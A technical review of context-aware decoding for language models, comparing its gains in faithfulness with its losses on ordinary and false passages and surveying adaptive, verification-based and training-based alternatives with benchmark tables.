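In *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization*, Zhichao Xu (2023) tested CAD on summaries that answer a particular question about a document. This task is closer to how people use a search assistant than summarizing a whole news article is.

Across eight language models, CAD raised the FactKB score, but ROUGE scores stayed flat or fell, whereas the original paper by Shi and colleagues had found gains on both. Raising the contrast strength made summaries more faithful but reduced their overlap with the human-written ones. A lower ROUGE score doesn't prove that a summary is worse, since a good summary can use different words. But the result suggests that the gains in faithfulness carry over to other tasks more reliably than the gains in overall quality.

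### Costs and limits

CAD needs two predictions for every token, one with the document and one without it. Both come from the full-sized model, whereas contrastive decoding gets its extra prediction from a small one. The input without the document is shorter, which saves some work, but Xu found that CAD still required more computation and generated text more slowly than ordinary decoding.

The method also needs the model's logits, which companies that sell access to their models often withhold. Shi and colleagues said this might prevent them from using ChatGPT and GPT-4. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) could compare GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 with and without a document, but still couldn't run CAD on either because OpenAI doesn't expose the logits for each token. In practice, CAD is mostly usable by people who run models themselves and by companies that own closed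 models.

Users of the method have to choose α. Shi and colleagues found that 0.5 beat ordinary decoding on all three datasets where they varied α, and they reported in their 2023 preprint that higher values helped further on knowledge conflicts. They acknowledge that the best value may differ between models and tasks, and suggest tuning it on a few examples, as people do with temperature. That works if the examples resemble later inputs. But when a system answers questions from search results, its developers don't know in advance which documents will contradict the model's memory, or which of those will be right.

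*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) points out that a fixed α also applies equally to every token. The rule depends on the document being trustworthy, a condition Shi and colleagues included when they described CAD as a way to override a model's prior with "reliable and trusted information".

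## When does context-aware decoding make answers worse, and what can be done about it?

Context-aware decoding (CAD) depends on a trustworthy passage. Search results and uploaded files can be wrong, and when they are, CAD can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

Suppose a passage wrongly calls Lyon the capital of France, and a model has to name the capital (the numbers are invented):

| Answer | Without passage | With passage | CAD, α = 0.5 | CAD, α = 1 |
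|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Lyon | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.86 |

Ordinary decoding still answers Paris, because the false passage weakens the model's preference for it without reversing it. With CAD, the answer changes to Lyon once the contrast strength α passes about 0.10. These numbers are almost the same as in the World Cup example, where the document was right and CAD helped. The formula uses only the model's probabilities, which don't show which source is right.

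CAD can also make answers worse when the passage is correct. Tao and Agrawal asked a model who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, and supplied a passage naming Michael Gambon, the right answer. The model answered correctly without the passage, and with it under ordinary decoding. With CAD, it answered Richard Harris, the first actor.

### Blending the two sources or going beyond them

In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Runze Jiang and colleagues extended the CAD formula to negative values of its strength parameter, α. At α = −1, the passage has no effect and the model answers from its prior. Values between −1 and 0 blend the predictions made with and without the passage. A value of 0 gives ordinary decoding, and values above 0 amplify the passage's effect on the predictions.

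For any two competing answers, this amounts to moving along a straight line. The log-odds of two answers are the logarithm of one probability divided by the other, and under the formula they equal

log-odds with passage + α × (log-odds with passage − log-odds without)

In the invented example, the log-odds of Paris over Lyon are 2.20 without the passage and 0.20 with it. Raising α by 1 therefore lowers them by 2.00, and they reach zero at α = 0.10. A blend of the two values would stay between them, but increasing α can lower the log-odds without limit. Jiang and colleagues conclude that no fixed α suits both true and false passages.

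To test this, they built TriState-Bench, which sorts facts by what each model already knows. They asked a model about each fact in three wordings, without a passage, and kept the facts it got right every time or wrong every time. They then added true or false passages and drew 400 questions for each combination in the table. The table shows exact-match scores, in percent, for the base version of Llama 3 8B, which has not been trained to follow instructions.

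| α | Prior wrong, passage true | Prior right, passage false | Prior right, passage true |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (no passage) | 2.0 | 91.5 | 91.0 |
| −0.5 | 40.8 | 42.5 | 89.3 |
| −0.25 | 70.5 | 17.8 | 81.8 |
| 0 (ordinary) | 59.5 | 4.5 | 64.8 |
| 0.5 | 33.0 | 1.0 | 30.5 |
| 1 | 21.8 | 0.8 | 21.3 |

The negative values support the argument. Between −1 and −0.25, every gain on true passages comes with a loss on false ones.

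We can learn much less about CAD itself from the false passages. Ordinary decoding scored only 4.5% on them, and between 1% and 5% across the four base models tested, so CAD could lower the scores only slightly. The prompt also included an instruction to answer "using only the references listed below", so a model that repeated the false passage was following instructions. On NQ-Swap, the same behaviour would count as a success.

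The theory also leaves out the case CAD was designed for. When the prior is wrong and the passage is true, Jiang and colleagues assume that the passage already makes the right answer the most likely one. Ordinary decoding would then get the question right, and CAD could not improve on it. In the Argentina example, the document made "Three" more likely but left "Two" ahead, so only a positive α changes the answer. Jiang and colleagues also argue that when the model favours the right answer both with and without the passage, CAD needs a strength far above zero to reverse it. The Paris example shows that 0.10 can be enough.

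### Why answers from true passages got worse

The last column of the table is more worrying for CAD. There the model knew the answer and the passage confirmed it, yet CAD at α = 1 cut the score from 65% to 21%. Jiang and colleagues found three kinds of failure, each in a different model:

- **Running on.** Asked which country has the most pyramids, Llama 3 8B answered Sudan and then went on copying the passage. Once the answer is complete, the passage makes further text slightly more likely relative to the marker that ends the output, and CAD magnifies that difference.
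- **Stopping early.** Qwen2.5 7B wrote "Alexander" for Alexander Fleming and "Greenland" for the Greenland shark. Here CAD magnified the probability of the end marker instead.
- **Noise.** Mistral 7B produced rows of underscores and scraps of web pages, the kind of stray tokens that CAD, lacking a plausibility threshold, can let through.

The first kind is partly due to scoring. Exact match counts "Sudan" followed by a sentence about Sudan as wrong, even though the answer is right. Even under ordinary decoding, Llama 3 8B scored 91% without a passage and 65% with one that confirmed the answer, and longer answers may explain some of that drop too. But a truncated name or a row of underscores is wrong under any scoring method.

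### How large is the loss?

Several teams have tested CAD on Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Swap, which pairs real Google queries with Wikipedia passages. Their papers include *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The table gives results on the unaltered passages. "Tuned" means trained to follow instructions.

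| Tested by | Model | Score | Ordinary | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, base | Exact match | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, tuned | Exact match | 31.1 | 21.2 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Accuracy | 67.4 | 51.0 |
| Tao and Agrawal | Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | Exact match | 35.2 | 35.2 |
| Tao and Agrawal | Llama 3.1 70B, tuned | Exact match | 42.3 | 23.3 |
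| Tao and Agrawal | Ministral 3 8B, tuned | Exact match | 37.6 | 38.4 |
| Lee and colleagues | Average of six tuned models | F1 | 76.0 | 72.5 |

Lee and colleagues found by far the mildest trade-off among the studies that reported a loss. CAD lowered their six models' scores by an average of 2.1 points across three sets of ordinary passages. On counterfactual passages, which support a false answer, it raised the models' scores for following the passage by 7.8 points.

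Neither the contrast strength nor the scoring explains why Lee and colleagues found a so much smaller loss than the 17 points Jiang and colleagues found for the base model. Jiang and colleagues fixed the contrast strength, α, at 1, and Lee and colleagues also chose 1 after trying four strengths on separate questions. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words, but the base model's F1 fell by 17 points as well, from 47.7 to 30.7.

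Instruction tuning probably accounts for part of the gap, since the tuned Llama 3 8B lost 10 points while the base version lost 17. Tuned models also seem to react less to changes in decoding generally. In *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a method that raises the probability of the passage words a model is drawing on. It improved exact match by 17.67% on base models but by only 2.25% on tuned ones. But tuning can't be the whole explanation, because the tuned Llama 3.1 70B lost 19 points, while the base models in the original CAD paper improved on ordinary questions.

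The prompt may matter as much. Lee and colleagues asked for "a few words at most", which discourages long answers, while Jiang and colleagues set no length. Scores can also depend on how the software handles the end of an answer. Tao and Agrawal report that Ministral 3 8B, using another contrastive method called CoCoA, scored 22.2% on one dataset when the software blocked the end marker for the first few tokens, and 63.2% when it didn't. Running the same models with both teams' prompts would show how much of CAD's loss comes from answers of the wrong length.

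The simplest precaution with CAD is to use a lower strength, α. In tests by Lee and colleagues, α = 0.5 gained 5.9 points on counterfactual passages and lost only 0.1 on ordinary ones. Raising α from 1 to 2 added almost nothing on counterfactual passages and increased the loss on ordinary ones to 7.7 points.

### Changing the strength at each token

AdaCAD, which Han Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, recalculates α at every token using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measures how much two probability distributions differ, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they have no overlap. AdaCAD adjusts the predictions very little when the passage has barely changed them.

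This limits the damage on ordinary passages, but the size of a disagreement doesn't show whether the passage or the model's prior knowledge is correct. In the Paris example, the divergence is about 0.12, just enough to put Lyon ahead by 0.51 to 0.49. In the Argentina example, it is about 0.09, too little to change the model's answer from "Two". AdaCAD would therefore get both invented cases wrong.

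Jiang and colleagues proposed adaptive regime routing, which adds a gate that chooses the sign of α. The gate compares the model's top probability with and without the passage. If the passage makes the model more confident, α is positive; otherwise it is negative, which pulls the answer back towards the prior. The divergence again sets the size of α.

On false passages, this raised exact match for the four base models to between 16% and 33%, which was a large improvement, but most answers were still wrong. A model's confidence is only a rough guide to whether its answer is true. The gate recovers the correct answer, Paris, because the model was more confident without the passage (0.90 against 0.55). For the same reason, it makes "Two" more likely in the Argentina example, where the model's confident prior is out of date. On Natural Questions, the gate raised the base Llama 3 8B's score from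 31.6 to 36.4 but lowered Qwen2.5 7B's from 60.4 to 48.4.

No-Worse CAD, from Tao and Agrawal, is designed to avoid intervening in harmless cases. If the model's predictions with and without the passage are similar, and the model is confident without it, the method uses the prediction made without the passage, unchanged. Otherwise it uses ordinary decoding with the passage, and applies a contrast only if the model is then nearly undecided between its top two tokens. It applied the contrast to only 1% to 2% of tokens. In a smaller test, removing the contrast hardly changed the scores, so most of the benefit came from choosing between the predictions made with and without the passage.

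In the original paper, the method raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on Natural Questions from 35.2 to 48.6. But when Lee and colleagues built it from the paper's description, they found almost no change from ordinary sampling. On the invented examples, the method would keep both "Paris" and "Two", as the routing gate would.

Zhou and colleagues instead trained a small classifier to predict a conflict from the model's attention, the weights that determine how much it draws on each earlier token. Their system uses greedy decoding unless the classifier predicts a conflict. Llama 3 8B improved from 67.4 to 73.4 on Natural Questions and from 47.2 to 65.3 on NQ-Swap. This approach avoids CAD's loss on ordinary passages but requires labelled examples to train the classifier.

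### Checking the answer before changing it

Lee and colleagues found that CAD mostly harms answers that were already correct. On ordinary passages, it turned 12.2% of correct answers into errors, compared with 2.7% when they sampled a second answer instead. For example, when asked how many games in a row a basketball team had won, the model correctly answered 111, but CAD changed this to "two", the number of winning streaks the passage mentioned.

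Their remedy, Accept-or-Repair, works on whole answers:

1. Generate an answer in the ordinary way, with the passage.
2. If the answer's words occur in the passage, keep it.
3. Otherwise, generate an answer without the passage to find out what the model remembers.
4. Generate a replacement with CAD and, if the passage doesn't support it, another with a prompt-based contrast. Return the first supported one, and reject any that repeats the remembered answer when the passage favours a different one.

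If neither replacement has support, the procedure returns the first one it hasn't rejected. For multiple-choice questions, it removes a rejected option before generating the replacement.

The table compares this with other methods on the same six models. The first row gives scores, and the other rows give the change from those scores in points.

| Method | Counterfactual passages | Ordinary passages | Tokens processed |
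|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 | 1.00 |
| CAD, α = 1 | +7.8 | −2.1 | 1.18 |
| AdaCAD | +3.2 | +0.1 | 1.18 |
| No-Worse CAD | +0.3 | +0.1 | 1.18 |
| Instruction to use only the passage | +2.2 | 0.0 | 1.03 |
| That instruction with CAD | +9.6 | −3.6 | 1.21 |
| Accept-or-Repair | +12.5 | +2.3 | 1.71 |

Accept-or-Repair was the only method that clearly improved both kinds of score. On ordinary passages, it turned only 4 of 24,639 correct answers into wrong ones. The extra tokens add less time than one would expect from the table, because the procedure can generate the remembered answer and the first replacement together. With Qwen3 8B on ordinary questions, it took 1.30 times as long as sampling, about the same as CAD.

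Much of the 12.5-point gain comes from multiple-choice questions, which make up half of the counterfactual average. On those questions, removing the remembered option alone raised ordinary sampling from 63.6 to 74.5, and the full method reached 80.4. On NQ-Swap, where models write their own answers, the full method gained 8.3 points. Step 2 depends on short answers that appear word for word in the passage, so a summary would need a different check. The method also doesn't guard against false passages. It would probably change Paris to Lyon, because Lyon is the answer in the text.

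The plain instruction was to use only the passage, "even if the passage contradicts what you know". It improved scores on counterfactual passages less than CAD did, but it barely lowered scores on ordinary ones, and it also works with commercial models whose logits aren't available. On some models it did better overall. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average of the counterfactual and ordinary scores was 68.9 with ordinary sampling, 68.9 with CAD and 73.4 with the instruction.

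### Training a model to stay with its sources

Training can also make a model follow its sources, without the contrast that CAD computes at each token. He, Yen and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*. Their team included Zettlemoyer, Weijia Shi and Yulia Tsvetkov, who had all worked on CAD.

In their task, a model receives an instruction and a list of short factual statements, and writes a longer text such as a biography. In the full version, it must include every statement and add no others. In the partial version, it may omit some but still may not add any. Another language model splits the text into claims and checks them against the list. The score for the full version is F1, which combines the share of the text's claims that are on the list with the share of the list that is in the text. The score for the partial version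 is only the first share, called precision.

He and his colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in two stages. They first fine-tuned it on examples of the task. Then they removed some statements at random from each list and had the fine-tuned model write a new text from the rest, which gave them two lists, each with a matching text. They trained the model to prefer the text that matched the list it was given, so that it learned to detect when a text included too much or too little.

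Average F1 on the full version rose from 69.1% to 91.0%, and precision on the partial version rose from 73.6% to 93.3%. F1 rose most, from 23.7% to 81.0%, on biographies that credited one famous person with another's life, where the statements contradict what the model learned in training. Still, only 28.0% of texts in the full version matched their lists exactly, about the same as for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

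He and colleagues also compared the trained model directly with CAD, running CAD on the model they had started from:

| Task | Ordinary | CAD | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions with retrieved passages (exact match) | 52.5 | 56.2 | 61.5 |
| Naming people born in a given place (precision) | 65.9 | 63.6 | 86.0 |

The trained model beat CAD on both tasks. CAD did slightly worse than ordinary decoding on the second task, but that difference is within the margin of error. Training requires suitable data and access to the model's weights, but unlike CAD, the trained model doesn't have to run twice for each token.

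Like CAD, the trained model follows the context it is given, true or not. So for the birthplace task, He and colleagues had a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, draft an answer and check each claim several times. The trained model then wrote its answer from the claims that passed.
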